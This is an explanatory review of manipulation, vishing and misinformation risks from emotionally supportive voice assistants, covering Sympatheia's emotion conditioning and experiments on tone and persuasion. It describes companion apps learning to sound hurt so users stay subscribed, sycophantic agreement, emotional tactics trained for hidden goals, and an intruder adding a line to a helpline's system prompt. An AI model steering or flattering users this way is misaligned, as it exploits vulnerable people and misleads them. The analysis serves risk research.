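# Manipulation, phishing and disinformation risks of emotionally supportive voice assistants

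## What emotionally supportive voice assistants are and how they can be misused

An emotionally supportive voice assistant is an AI system that converses in speech and adapts its words and tone to comfort or encourage the listener. If it estimates from a caller's voice that he is upset, it says something kind and slows down before answering his question, whereas older assistants read out the same answer in the same voice to everyone. Companies already use conversational software for customer service, sales and health care. In *Expressivity and Speech Synthesis*, a survey of research on emotional artificial speech, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024) expect these fields to be early adopters of expressive voices. They write that such an agent may come across as helpful, empathetic, or having any other trait "desirable to their creators". Much of the risk of misuse arises because someone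 other than the listener may choose the assistant's personality.

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm, pace and pauses of speech, not its words. "I'm fine" can be a reassurance or a complaint depending on prosody. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through any form of communication, honest or not. Manipulation is narrower. It means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. This distinction is hard to apply to voices because a warm tone gives no reasons, yet people don't usually consider a nurse manipulative for using one. Whether warmth is manipulative seems to depend on whether it calms a patient enough to weigh the reasons or substitutes for reasons that do not exist.

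Voice phishing (or vishing) is fraud by phone or voice message that tricks people into giving up money, credentials or personal data. People often confuse it with voice cloning, which uses a sample of a real person's voice to synthesize speech that sounds like them. Vishing doesn't require a cloned voice, and cloning also has legitimate uses, such as in film. Misinformation is false information that people spread for any reason, and disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false. Compliance means doing, or saying one would do, what a caller or assistant asks.

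When an artificial caller talks someone out of her savings, its tone of voice may have persuaded her. The script may instead have been enough on its own, in which case it would also have worked in a flat voice or an email. Or neither may have been very persuasive, and the scam succeeded because the software was cheap enough to place ten thousand calls until somebody said yes. Each cause needs a different remedy, but reports of successful scams rarely show which one mattered.

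### One spoken exchange, step by step

Suppose a man asks his assistant when his rent is due. The words are neutral, but his voice is thin and quick.

The software first estimates his emotion. It can do this with categories, picking one word from a fixed list, often the six "basic" emotions of the psychologist Paul Ekman (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). Or it can place him on two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from drowsy to keyed-up. Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, let both scales run from −1 to +1. Their research assistant, which shares the paper's name, uses twelve named emotions as fixed points on this plane, each with a matching way to reply. Seven of the twelve give the idea:

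| Speaker's state | Valence | Arousal | Aim of the reply | Tone of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | −0.75 | −0.65 | Comfort, validate the sadness, answer | Warm, gentle, reassuring |
| Anxious | −0.40 | +0.65 | Reassure, then give clear, concrete facts | Soft, soothing, steady |
| Angry | −0.85 | +0.85 | Validate the anger, then answer calmly | Calm, firm, controlled |
| Frustrated | −0.80 | +0.35 | Show understanding, then be practical | Calm, patient, steady |
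| Disgusted | −0.82 | −0.20 | Validate the disgust, answer without lingering | Calm, brief, slightly distanced |
| Happy | +0.85 | +0.35 | Share the happiness while answering | Cheerful, warm, upbeat |
| Neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | Answer without commenting on feelings | Neutral, clear, friendly |

Dindar and colleagues chose the coordinates as rules of thumb after looking at earlier emotion charts and word ratings, and they don't claim that sadness is at −0.75 for everyone.

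The advantage of a plane over a list is that it has room for doubt. If a separate classifier, say one that reads the man's face through a camera, cannot decide between two emotions, the system multiplies the probability of each emotion by its coordinates and adds up the results:

estimated position = Σ (probability of emotion *k*) × (coordinates of emotion *k*)

If the classifier gives 60 per cent to anxious and 40 per cent to sad, valence is 0.6 × (−0.40) + 0.4 × (−0.75) = −0.54, and arousal is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × (−0.65) = 0.13. The resulting point can be closest to an emotion the classifier gave no weight. In this example, the nearest of the twelve fixed points is frustrated. Dindar and colleagues acknowledge that a single point cannot fully represent a blend of feelings.

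The designers pair each emotional state with a strategy for the content of the reply, because copying a speaker's anger or panic would be a mistake. In one of their training examples, a worried speaker asks how to request a raise without seeming greedy. The reply starts with reassurance that nerves are normal, then gives advice about looking up market rates and preparing examples of good work, and ends with praise for the speaker's courage.

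The developer then has to set the system's tone, and Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller describe three ways to do it. The developer can choose a label from a fixed set, such as "happy", or describe the voice in ordinary language. The third option is to supply a short recording in the desired style, though the software struggles to separate the style from the speaker's age, sex and accent. Describing the voice takes the least skill, and it suits fraudsters as well as developers.

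Finally, text-to-speech software turns the written text into spoken audio. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study of harms from artificial speech, describes the usual design. One module analyses the text for pronunciation, intonation, rhythm and emphasis. An acoustic model uses this analysis to predict how the speech should sound, and a vocoder turns the prediction into a waveform. The man hears a soft and steady voice tell him that his rent is due on Friday.

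### A chain of components or a single model

For years, developers built voice assistants as a chain in which speech recognition transcribed the user's words, a language model composed an answer, and text-to-speech read it aloud. The transcript omits tone, so "When is my rent due?" reads the same whether the speaker is bored or close to tears, and the language model has no cue to offer comfort. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate written step, so the speaker's tone can shape the reply directly.

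A chain of separate models sometimes scores higher for empathy than a single speech model. Dindar and colleagues tested a chain in which Qwen3-Omni, a general model that accepts audio, wrote a reply and a description of how to say it, and a text-to-speech program followed the description. Another copy of Qwen3-Omni graded the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. When the user sounded neutral and a prompt stated the emotion, the chain scored 3.13, against 2.59 for Qwen3-Omni speaking by itself. When users sounded emotional, the chain scored lower, 4.52 to 4.69. This chain began with an audio model, so it avoided the transcript problem. Still, anyone can already assemble a passably sympathetic voice from off-the-shelf parts, and a safeguard that covers only the newest speech-to-speech models would miss it.

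More recently, some voice assistants have become able to listen and speak at the same time, which engineers call full duplex. Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI's earlier voice system for ChatGPT, waited for the person to stop before it spoke. Its successor, GPT-Live, processes incoming and outgoing sound continuously. It can pass a hard question to a second model and keep talking while that model works, according to *one model talks another one thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, handles interruptions and backchannels, the small noises such as "mm-hmm" that people make while someone else is speaking. Whoever deploys it chooses its voice and describes its role in plain text. NVIDIA's suggested roles range from a customer service agent to "just someone to talk to".

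By its own account, the payments company Block has gone furthest in this direction. Block's *Dessa* web page describes a full-duplex model that the company trained on recorded human conversation and no text. In the company's clips, the model laughs mid-sentence, gasps at a surprise and gives advice in what Block calls a genuinely empathetic voice. The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) describes it as a research preview, and clips chosen by a company for its own launch are weak evidence of how a typical conversation would go. Block also says the model runs on a high-end MacBook. If so, people could run it on a private laptop, where no provider could watch for fraud or cut off a caller.

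Overlapping speech matters to someone in distress because comfort depends on timing. A murmur while the person is still talking shows that somebody is following, but two seconds later it sounds like a bad phone connection. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller recall that when Google demonstrated an assistant making a phone call, the audience cheered at its "mm-hmm". The awkward gap after each sentence has probably been one of the clearest signs that a caller is a machine, and full duplex, which lets an assistant listen and speak at the same time, removes that gap.

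### How Sympatheia conditions speech on emotion

A team at Columbia University designed Sympatheia and published nearly everything about it. They started from GLM-4-Voice, an existing speech-to-speech model. Its first component converts incoming speech into units of sound, called tokens, at a rate of 12.5 per second. A language model with nine billion parameters processes these and produces tokens for the reply, which a decoder turns into audio.

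The team also added a line to the system prompt, the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation, giving the user's emotion as two numbers, valence and arousal. An ordinary model would make little use of this line, so the team fine-tuned this one on about 18,000 synthetic exchanges, written by one AI model and spoken by another. About 12,000 of them pair an emotional question with a fitting answer. The other 6,000 consist of 500 questions in a neutral voice, each with twelve different answers, one per emotion. Since the question sounds the same all twelve times, the model can tell which answer fits only from the two numbers. The team deleted the numbers from a third of the emotional examples so that the model would also learn to work from the voice alone.

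Conditioning on the numbers changes the output a great deal. With neutral questions, the AI judge gave Sympatheia 4.37 out of 5 for empathy when the numbers were present and 1.88 when they were not, barely above the original GLM-4-Voice's 1.76. When the speaker's own voice carried the emotion, Sympatheia scored 4.74, but Qwen3-Omni scored 4.69 with no special training, so Sympatheia's advantage is mostly in cases where the voice reveals little emotion.

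The judge came from the same family of models that generated the training data, which Dindar and colleagues acknowledge could bias the scores, so the human ratings deserve more weight. Twenty listeners in the United States gave Sympatheia 3.86 out of 5 for emotional fit, compared with 3.32 for its nearest competitor. Responding well to sad users matters most for such a system, but the human score for those responses was only 3.57, based on a handful of ratings.

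Sympatheia's voice changed too. Emotions with higher arousal went with higher pitch (a correlation of 0.40), more variable pitch (0.46) and faster speech (0.29). These effects are moderate, and because a single setting changes both wording and tone, none of the empathy scores can be attributed to the voice alone. The study also did not measure whether listeners trusted Sympatheia more or followed its suggestions, so it does not show whether emotional fit increases influence.

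The system can be misused because the model accepts whatever two numbers the operator enters in the prompt to describe the user's emotion. The numbers can come from a camera, the user's own description of how he feels, or an electroencephalogram (a recording of electrical activity in the brain). All three sources raised the empathy scores, with facial expression raising them from 1.92 to 3.64. But an operator could also ignore the user and enter the coordinates for sadness because callers who receive sympathy stay on the line longer.

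Others could build a similar system without much difficulty, since the fine-tuning took about eight hours on four graphics processors and the team released the code, the data and its additions to the model. Dindar and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could encourage misplaced trust or make conversations "more persuasive or manipulative". They propose limits such as sensing only with the user's agreement and a way to switch off the emotional conditioning.

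### Four routes to harm

The same soothing voice can do harm in quite different ways. It helps to know who controls the voice, because that determines who could stop the harm and whether anyone intends it.

In the simplest case, a criminal builds a voice assistant to make scam calls. For example, a retired teacher might get a call from "the care team" at her bank. The assistant notices her alarm, tells her she has done nothing wrong, and stays on the line, patient and kind, while she moves her savings to a "safe" account. Human fraudsters have long run this scheme. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller call vishing (voice phishing) a major problem even when humans do it, and expect artificial speech to make it worse by scaling it up. Whether a kind manner also makes the scam more profitable is a separate question. Safeguards in commercial assistants do little to prevent such calls, because the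 criminal can choose software that has none.

A company can also steer its own users. Suppose a man tells his companion app that he wants to cancel his subscription. The app lowers its voice, sounds a little hurt, says it will miss their evenings, and mentions a discount on the yearly plan. Designers call a feature built to steer users against their own interests a deceptive design pattern, or dark pattern. If the company trains its model to keep subscribers, and a hurt voice keeps them, the model can learn to use one without any employee scripting it. Unlike in the bank call, the firm responsible is known and regulators can reach it.

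In the third route, an outsider alters or imitates an assistant that people already trust. For example, an intruder could get into the settings of a bereavement helpline and add a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend a certain "memorial fund". Callers who have talked to this voice for months would have no reason to doubt it. The intruder could also copy the helpline's voice and phone the callers himself, without breaking into the system. GPT-Live offers nine preset voices and blocks attempts to mimic real people, but those restrictions don't apply to other software an impostor might use.

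The last route involves no intent to deceive. For example, a woman awake at two in the morning asks whether her two prescriptions are safe together. The assistant gently tells her that worrying is natural, that the combination is fine and that she should get some rest, but the combination is dangerous. This is misinformation rather than disinformation because nobody lied. Tone may matter most in cases like this, since a flat, hesitant voice might have led her to check with a pharmacist.

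Sympatheia's materials show how such errors could slip through. The instructions for its training data call for replies that validate disgust directly. In one sample, a speaker calls smartphone "hacks" sickening, and the reply agrees at some length that they are revolting. This is a harmless, small example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The judge graded emotional exchanges on acknowledgement, validation and meaningful support, but not on whether the answer was true. The team used 100 neutral questions to check that fine-tuning had not damaged ordinary question-answering with the emotional conditioning off, but did not check factual accuracy with it on.

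The security researcher Sarah Gordon would give this last route priority. Her *Built to be believed* argues that simulated care is a threat even without an attacker, because the product succeeds only if users take the care as real. Her hypothetical examples are a grief-support model that slowly shifts its tone or introduces disinformation, a support bot that collects sensitive data in the name of helping, and a companion that nudges people towards purchases. She also says that emotional mimicry bypasses people's critical filters, so training them to spot deception will not protect them. That would make warnings and labels nearly useless, but she offers no experimental evidence for it. It takes less proof to accept her observation that people turn to these systems when they are lonely or distressed, which is when a bad suggestion does the most harm.

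### What speech researchers warned of

Three 2024 works by researchers in speech and conversational systems warn of most of these dangers, but none tested whether an expressive voice changes what a listener believes or does.

Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller divide their field into two stages. In the first, which they consider nearly solved, a system learns to express an emotion in a single sentence. In the second, it learns which emotions to express over the course of a conversation to achieve a goal. They give the example of an assistant that aims to befriend someone. It opens cheerfully, detects that the user is dejected, responds with empathy and some dejection of its own, and then tries an uplifting remark. A developer could train this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a reward when it gets closer to the goal, and adjusts. The researchers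 point out that befriending might itself serve a larger goal. That goal could be to support the user, or to influence or deceive them. The system would learn the same skill either way, and an observer who saw only the friendly part of the conversation could not tell which goal it served.

Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller also worry about cues that listeners never notice. Researchers can fool an image or speech classifier with changes to a signal too small for a person to perceive, and the two suggest that a system trained on human reactions might find comparable weak spots in people. This is the most speculative part of their case. They support it with studies in which the framing of a question or an inconspicuous cue in the surroundings affected people's choices, which is far from showing that a hidden frequency could make people spend money. They are more convincing when they write that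 an AI would need more charm than any human leader to rule the world, but that a misinformation campaign might need only the level of "mediocre salesmen". A campaign at that level would depend mostly on the number of calls it made.

In *The Voice*, Feldman (2024) argues that generative AI makes it possible to influence individuals on an industrial scale by changing a voice's pitch, tempo, volume and intonation. The title comes from the novel *Dune*, in which a secretive sisterhood controls people through fine adjustments of speech. Feldman thinks the gravest danger comes from people who use this technique deliberately. For example, a lower, slower, more confident voice could make a candidate's message sound more credible, while a higher, hesitant one could make an opponent seem unreliable.

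Feldman calls his paper a provocation, and it should be read as one. The studies he cites on pitch concern how people perceive a speaker, for instance as more authoritative. Finding a speaker trustworthy is different from sending him money. The paper's one demonstration involves no voice. He gave GPT-4 a copy of a famous phishing email, and the model flagged it as almost certainly malicious. His best real example is an old video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, which somebody had slowed down without using AI until she seemed drunk. The edit changed how her words came across but left the words themselves intact.

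Hutiri and colleagues come closest to providing data, with 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which artificial speech did harm or exposed a danger. They sorted the incidents by how the victim encountered the technology and by what the responsible people intended. Some victims are the technology's subject, such as voice actors whose recordings companies used to train synthetic voices. Others interact with it, suffer from it without ever hearing it, or are excluded by it. The responsible people could have planned the harm or caused it carelessly while pursuing something else. Hutiri and colleagues assign no intent to the AI systems themselves, so responsibility lies with the people who built or deployed the voice.

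A single incident can involve several kinds of victim. In the "swatting" attacks in the United States, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report bomb threats, and armed police went to schools, hospitals and private homes. The callers deceived the police, who then endangered people who had never heard the voice. In other cases, grandparents lost money because they believed that a grandchild had been in an accident. Hutiri and colleagues list eight incidents in which a synthetic voice deceived someone who interacted with it.

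Hutiri and colleagues found no speech incidents in which a person was "manipulated or persuaded by" an AI system, the harm most closely tied to emotionally supportive assistants, or became "reliant on" one. An extended version of their scheme includes both harms, but takes them from an earlier taxonomy of risks from text-based language models. Their absence from the speech incidents is only weakly reassuring. The databases contain only reported incidents, and a person whom a kind voice has talked into a bad purchase may never learn that there was anything to report. The collection also ends in 2023, before the current full-duplex assistants.

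Hutiri and colleagues use "hazard" for a source of potential harm and "risk" for how likely and how severe the harm is. In those terms, the first bank call and the two o'clock prescription are hazards, and the risk they pose is unknown. They add that testing a model's output can reveal dangerous or false information, but not financial loss or damage to public trust. Finding those requires studying how people respond to what they hear and what makes them vulnerable to it.

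## What a warm tone of voice does to trust and choices

The simplest way to test the effect of a tone of voice is to have an assistant say the same sentence in two tones. Suppose it recommends a savings account to half of the listeners in a warm voice and to the rest in a flat one. If more people in the first half open the account, the tone made the difference, because everyone heard the same words. Few experiments isolate tone this well. Researchers often adjust the text to suit the voice, or pair a sad voice with a sad situation, so some of the effect may come from the words.

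The outcome a study measures also matters. Ratings of liking and trust are common because they are easy to collect, but a fraudster needs people to comply with a request.

The experiments so far suggest that tone can change people's choices, but the tone that changes them is often not a warm one. In the most detailed experiment, a friendly voice made people slightly more willing to buy products and slightly less willing to believe factual information.

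### Why tone might influence people

One explanation is that people respond to a talking machine as though it were a person, even when they know it isn't. Psychologists call this idea "computers are social actors". *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) lists several findings that fit it, including that students found older-sounding synthetic instructors more credible and that people preferred healthcare robots that spoke with a local accent. If the idea is right, someone may hesitate to hang up on a kind artificial voice because it feels rude, as it would with a kind person.

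Listeners also use tone to judge intent. People tend to judge strangers on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions), and the same paper cites a study of 2,187 people in which these two qualities mattered most for trust in AI. Listeners form such impressions partly from pitch and rhythm, even when the speaker has no body, according to *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025). This habit is reasonable between humans, since it takes some effort to sound kind to a person you mean to harm, but a kind tone in a synthetic voice shows only that somebody chose that setting.

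People may also fail to notice that a voice is influencing them. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher quoted in the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), thinks voices are so subtle that we often "barely recognize" how people use them to persuade us. The evidence for this is mixed. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 24 listeners to identify the style of various synthetic voices. They chose the right style 72.2 per cent of the time, but could tell a normal version from an exaggerated one only 55.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. In the main experiment, which used different listeners, a few people noticed that the voice had changed and thought this was normal for shopping or news programmes.

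The 36 participants heard the tone but did not suspect it. Yet when the researchers later interviewed them and went through recordings of their sessions, 22 said the tone had affected their willingness to buy. This is some evidence against Gordon's claim that emotional mimicry bypasses people's critical filters. People can apparently spot the influence when asked about it, although by then they have already made the choice.

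The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, holds that people who lack the motivation or ability to think an argument through rely on surface cues such as tone. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) use it to explain their results in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*. The theory implies that tired or frightened listeners would be the easiest to sway, but the experiments on synthetic voices recruited mostly students and paid online volunteers, who were presumably calm.

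### Five voices on a mock website

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 36 Chinese participants with an average age of 22.6 used a mock website to shop and look up facts with the help of a female Mandarin voice. The voice was either neutral, like that of a commercial assistant, or had one of five styles. The team designed the authoritative voice to be slow and low, the friendly one to be relaxed and slightly higher, and the emotional one to vary in pitch and express feelings such as joy and sympathy. The other two were a fast, urgent voice and an uncertain one that paused often. Each style came in a normal and an exaggerated version.

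The voice was used for three tasks in each setting. In the shop, it steered people towards a particular product, urged them to buy, and discouraged them from returning goods or leaving bad reviews. In question-answering, it steered people towards a false statement, tried to make false information seem trustworthy, and tried to change how credible people found a review. The researchers counted how often people chose the target in the steering tasks and used ratings on seven-point scales for the others.

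The authoritative voice had the largest effect. In question-answering, it raised the false statement's share of choices from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent, and exaggerating the voice made no further difference. In the shop, the target product's share rose from 2.9 per cent with the neutral voice to 35.3 per cent with the normal authoritative voice and 61.7 per cent with the exaggerated one.

The abstract of the paper puts this last result as an increase of "up to +2027.6%". The arithmetic is correct:

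(61.7 − 2.9) ÷ 2.9 = 20.276, or 2,027.6 per cent

The 2,027.6 per cent increase in the shop is so large mainly because the starting share is so small. Shares of 2.9, 35.3 and 61.7 per cent match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34, allowing for rounding. If they arose that way, the baseline rests on a single choice. If one more person had picked the product with the neutral voice, the increase would have been about 950 per cent. Percentage points are a better measure here. The share rose by 58.8 points in the shop and 54.6 points in question-answering, so the two effects are about the same size, even though the relative increase in question-answering was only 240.5 per cent.

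An effect of more than 50 points is still very large, but the contrast between voices may partly explain it. People seem to have heard the target option in the styled voice and the alternatives in the neutral one, so the target may have stood out as much for sounding different as for sounding authoritative. This explanation may also apply to an earlier experiment. *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at the University of Luxembourg found a direct effect of synthetic voice cues on people's choices, but that work mostly concerned options presented by several artificial speakers. A single assistant with a constant voice, such as the "care team" that phones the retired teacher, offers no such contrast.

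### Friendly and emotional voices

For emotionally supportive assistants, the friendly and emotional voices matter more than the authoritative one. Each cell in the table shows the result with the neutral voice first, then with the styled voice. Scores are out of 7.

| Task | Emotional voice | Friendly voice |
|---|---|---|
| Shop: choose the target product | Rose at normal intensity, less when exaggerated | Rose at normal intensity, less when exaggerated |
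| Shop: intention to buy | 3.12 → 3.76 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| Shop: response when discouraged from returns and bad reviews | 3.06 → 3.67 | 3.29 → 3.85 |
| Questions: choose the false statement | 27.2% → 81.8% | 34.8% → 55.9% |
| Questions: trust in false information | 4.97 → 5.20 | 4.91 → 4.42 |
| Questions: trust when judging a review | 4.41 → 3.47 | 4.27 → 3.73 |

Both voices helped in the shop, though the gains were modest, at about a third to two-thirds of a point on the rating scales. Going from neutral to normal to exaggerated had no significant effect on the intention to buy across all the voices together, but the effect differed between voices.

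The results were different for factual questions. The emotional voice tripled the share of choices for the false statement, but it raised trust by less than a quarter of a point in the second task and lowered it by almost a full point in the third. The friendly voice lowered trust by about half a point in both tasks. One participant thought it too casual for the subject, and another said that overly friendly voices "resemble sales pitches". Others reacted well to emotion, including one who felt that the speaker "genuinely cared about my understanding", which is the impression a manipulator would want to give.

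People chose a statement more often when a friendly voice read it, but they trusted friendly voices less. These results are compatible, because someone can pick the most appealing of several statements without believing any of them much. The tasks also covered different topics, and friendliness may suit some better than others. The false statements were political, the information people rated for trust was about climate, and the last task used medical material.

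Exaggeration often backfired. A participant who liked a calm, friendly voice said that an exaggerated one "just feels fake". Research on human speakers suggests the same. In *Audio Mining*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared the vocal tone of video pitches on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with the funding they attracted. They expected speakers who seemed excessively emotional to come across as less competent and so to persuade less, as they explain in Consumer Researcher's *How Vocal Tones Impact Persuasion*. A company that wanted to steer its users by tone would therefore do best with a moderate voice, which is also harder to object to.

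The numbers in the table call for some caution. The researchers adjusted some of the text to fit the voices, so the wording was not strictly constant. In the task with false statements, the neutral voice's share also varied between 22.7, 27.2 and 34.8 per cent, depending on which style it was compared with. With so few listeners, this could easily be chance. The names of the styles can mislead too. The plan called for a friendly voice with a raised pitch and an authoritative one with a low pitch. But the normal friendly voice averaged 225 hertz, below both the authoritative voice (238) and the neutral one (248), so a higher pitch was not what made it sound friendly.

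The participants also spent no money. They clicked to show what they would buy on a mock shopping site, so they risked nothing by going along with a pleasant voice.

### Larger studies with smaller effects

Pias and colleagues surveyed a larger sample of 335 people online. They asked each person to imagine shopping with a voice assistant, which read short customer reviews of six household products in a single synthetic voice. After each review, people rated how likely they were to buy the product. At the end, they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

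Positive and neutral tones were more persuasive than negative ones. But nobody heard a good review in a sad voice or a bad review in a happy one, so comparing happy voices with sad ones also compares good reviews with bad ones. The fair comparison is between an emotional voice and a neutral voice reading the same type of review. For bad reviews, the neutral voice was more persuasive than a sad or frustrated one. For good reviews, where warmth should have helped, the happy and neutral voices were about equally persuasive.

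The comments help explain the tie. Some listeners found an upbeat voice authentic and welcoming, but others preferred a flat voice because it seemed unbiased, and one found the enthusiastic voice "suspicious". If warmth wins over some people and puts off others, the average will hide both effects. A company that learned which customers like warmth could use it only on them, and Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about personal preferences. The speaker's apparent age and sex also mattered a little. Middle-aged men and younger women sounded more persuasive than middle-aged women and younger men.

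Pias and colleagues also argue that tone affects purchases by making the voice more persuasive. Their data fit this explanation, but people rated the products before they rated the voice, so someone who already wanted the dishwasher soap may have rated the voice that recommended it higher.

*Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026) describes a larger online experiment with 580 people. The researchers varied how much the assistant's pitch rose and fell and how fast it spoke, and measured parasocial attraction, the one-sided liking that people can develop for a television presenter. More pitch variation increased this attraction when the assistant spoke fast, and people who felt more attracted to the assistant also trusted it more. Participants rated their own attraction and trust, and nobody had to act on that trust. Comforting voices also tend to be slow, so this result provides little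 evidence about them.

The most careful study varied the speed of a single word. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) played 594 people in Britain a request from an imaginary fitness app that ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". Some heard "Accept" spoken 20 per cent faster than normal, and others heard "Decline" spoken faster. The researchers registered in advance their prediction that the slower word would stand out and attract more choices. They also varied how much personal data the app wanted. The table gives the share of people who accepted.

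| What the app wanted | Normal speed | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness goals and gender, deleted after use | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Fitness goals and weight, kept six months and shared in Europe | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| Fitness goals and medical history, kept ten years and shared worldwide | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The prediction failed, as none of the differences between the speeds was statistically significant at any level of intrusiveness, and a faster "Accept" did not lead to more refusals overall. When Leschanowsky and colleagues merged the two groups that had heard a faster word, those people accepted slightly more often than the rest (p = .047, just under the usual cut-off of .05). The team chose this comparison after seeing the first results and advises caution. It suggests that people stop and think when the two options are equally prominent,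 and otherwise answer out of habit. That is possible, but a result this close to the cut-off could also be due to chance.

The content of the request, by contrast, had a clear effect. At normal speed, acceptance fell by 62 percentage points between the mildest request and the most intrusive one, while the largest gap between speeds was 16 points. One fast word is a much weaker treatment than a sympathetic voice throughout a call. Still, it is good news that people paid so much attention to what they were being asked to accept.

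Leschanowsky and colleagues also compared speech with text in a separate experiment, in which 343 people either read or heard a permission request. Those who heard it were less willing to accept the moderately intrusive version, and there was no significant difference for the other two versions. One person wrote that "using an AI voice did not fill me with confidence at all". *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports that people do not necessarily prefer a more human-sounding voice.

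None of these studies matched the voice to the listener's mood. A cheerful voice reading a soap review is a rather poor stand-in for a gentle voice answering someone close to tears. The effect there could be much larger, or the listener could find the voice intrusive.

### Voices that resemble the listener's own

A designer can also choose a voice that sounds like the customer. Hyun's research concerns timbre, the quality that lets us tell apart two voices with the same pitch and loudness. Timbre is separate from prosody, so an assistant could copy a person's timbre and still speak flatly.

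Hyun and her colleagues measured timbre with machine learning. They first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and found that entrepreneurs were more persuasive when their voices were similar to the investors'. They had no recordings of Kickstarter backers, so there they measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice. *A Threat or a Promise?*, Hyun's 2023 dissertation, reports an earlier version of this work with 2,791 campaigns. Campaigns whose speakers had more average voices raised more money. The effect was weaker when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed a campaign, which suggests that people rely less on the voice when they have better information.

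These two cases involved real money, unlike the experiments on synthetic tone, but the speakers were human and nobody assigned their voices at random. Entrepreneurs who sound like an investor may also come from the same region or have gone to similar schools, and the investor may be responding to that. Hyun controlled for gender and pitch, which only partly addresses this problem.

Hyun's laboratory experiments avoid this problem by controlling which voice people hear. In the dissertation, participants trusted a recommender more when its voice resembled their own, whether it was human or AI, and were more likely to accept its recommendation. The published paper, which includes four experiments with advertisements, also finds greater trust in similar voices. The AI voices resembled the participants' own but did not copy them exactly, Hyun explains in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*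 (2026). She thinks a closer copy might seem creepy, particularly if people learned that a company was doing it on purpose.

This technique would suit a voice assistant because users already speak to it, and Hyun's analyses need less than ten seconds of audio. She says it is unclear what companies currently do with the voices they record, and neither article gives an example of a firm that already sells things this way. The technique also differs from cloning a relative's voice. A mother who hears her daughter crying on the phone reacts to who she thinks is speaking, whereas the customer in Hyun's experiments hears a stranger who sounds a bit like him.

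### What happens when people know the voice is artificial

Much of the worry about warm voices assumes that synthetic emotion is convincing. Fan and Liu began by testing this in *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (2025). They had two human speakers and a text-to-speech system say 20 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as one about a parcel arriving today, in five ways: happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral. The 38 listeners correctly named the emotion in 79.82 per cent of the human clips and 72.65 per cent of the AI clips. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

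The AI voice did worst on the quieter emotions. Listeners recognised sadness in 69.85 per cent of its clips, compared with 81.87 per cent of the human ones, and the gap for fear was similar. They also rated the AI clips as less natural, at about 4.0 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for the human clips. This may be partly because human voices waver slightly in pitch and loudness from one vibration to the next, and clips with more of this roughness sounded more natural. The system could express emotion clearly enough but was weaker at sadness, which a comforting voice probably needs more than anger. Newer systems may well have narrowed the gap.

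Fan and Liu's second experiment tested the effect of an AI label, a statement to listeners that the voice is artificial. They told 26 people that every clip came from a human and 27 people that every clip came from an AI. Both groups actually heard a mixture, so any difference between them had to come from what they believed. Each person heard four clips, one for each emotion except fear, set in everyday situations such as a colleague giving feedback or someone asking for a donation.

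People who believed the speaker was human trusted it 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale. They also felt more empathy, were more willing to donate, and rated their likelihood of following the speaker's advice about 15 points higher out of 100. The emotion in the voice had no significant effect on that rating. Fan and Liu tied each emotion to particular situations, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of tone, but labelling the speaker as human clearly mattered more.

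The AI label reduced trust in happy voices less than half as much as in angry ones. The gap in trust between the two groups was 1.37 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary) for angry clips, 0.73 for sad ones and 0.57 for happy ones. Fan and Liu suspect that a very cheerful human can seem insincere, whereas people expect a machine to be cheerful. If they are right, a friendly assistant that openly says it is an AI would keep a good part of its appeal, and an honest company would have less reason to hide the label.

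Other evidence suggests that expressive AI voices are at a disadvantage even when they don't sound angry. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, 40 Chinese listeners rated recordings of eight speakers and AI clones of their voices. The human voices seemed friendlier and more trustworthy. A confident tone improved the ratings of both, and on many social qualities it helped the clones more. But greater expressiveness went with more social appeal only in the human voices. The researchers conclude that listeners treat AI as an outsider and give it less credit for the same behaviour. However, "expressive" here mostly meant fast, loud and confident, so a soft, comforting clone might do better.

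How much a label would protect people in practice is less clear. Fan and Liu had no group that heard the clips without a label, so the gap of 1.16 points could mean that the AI label lowered trust, the human label raised it, or both. In most real calls, the caller doesn't say whether they are human or artificial. If people assume that an unlabelled caller is human, an AI label could lower their trust by most of those 1.16 points, but it would have less effect if they already have doubts.

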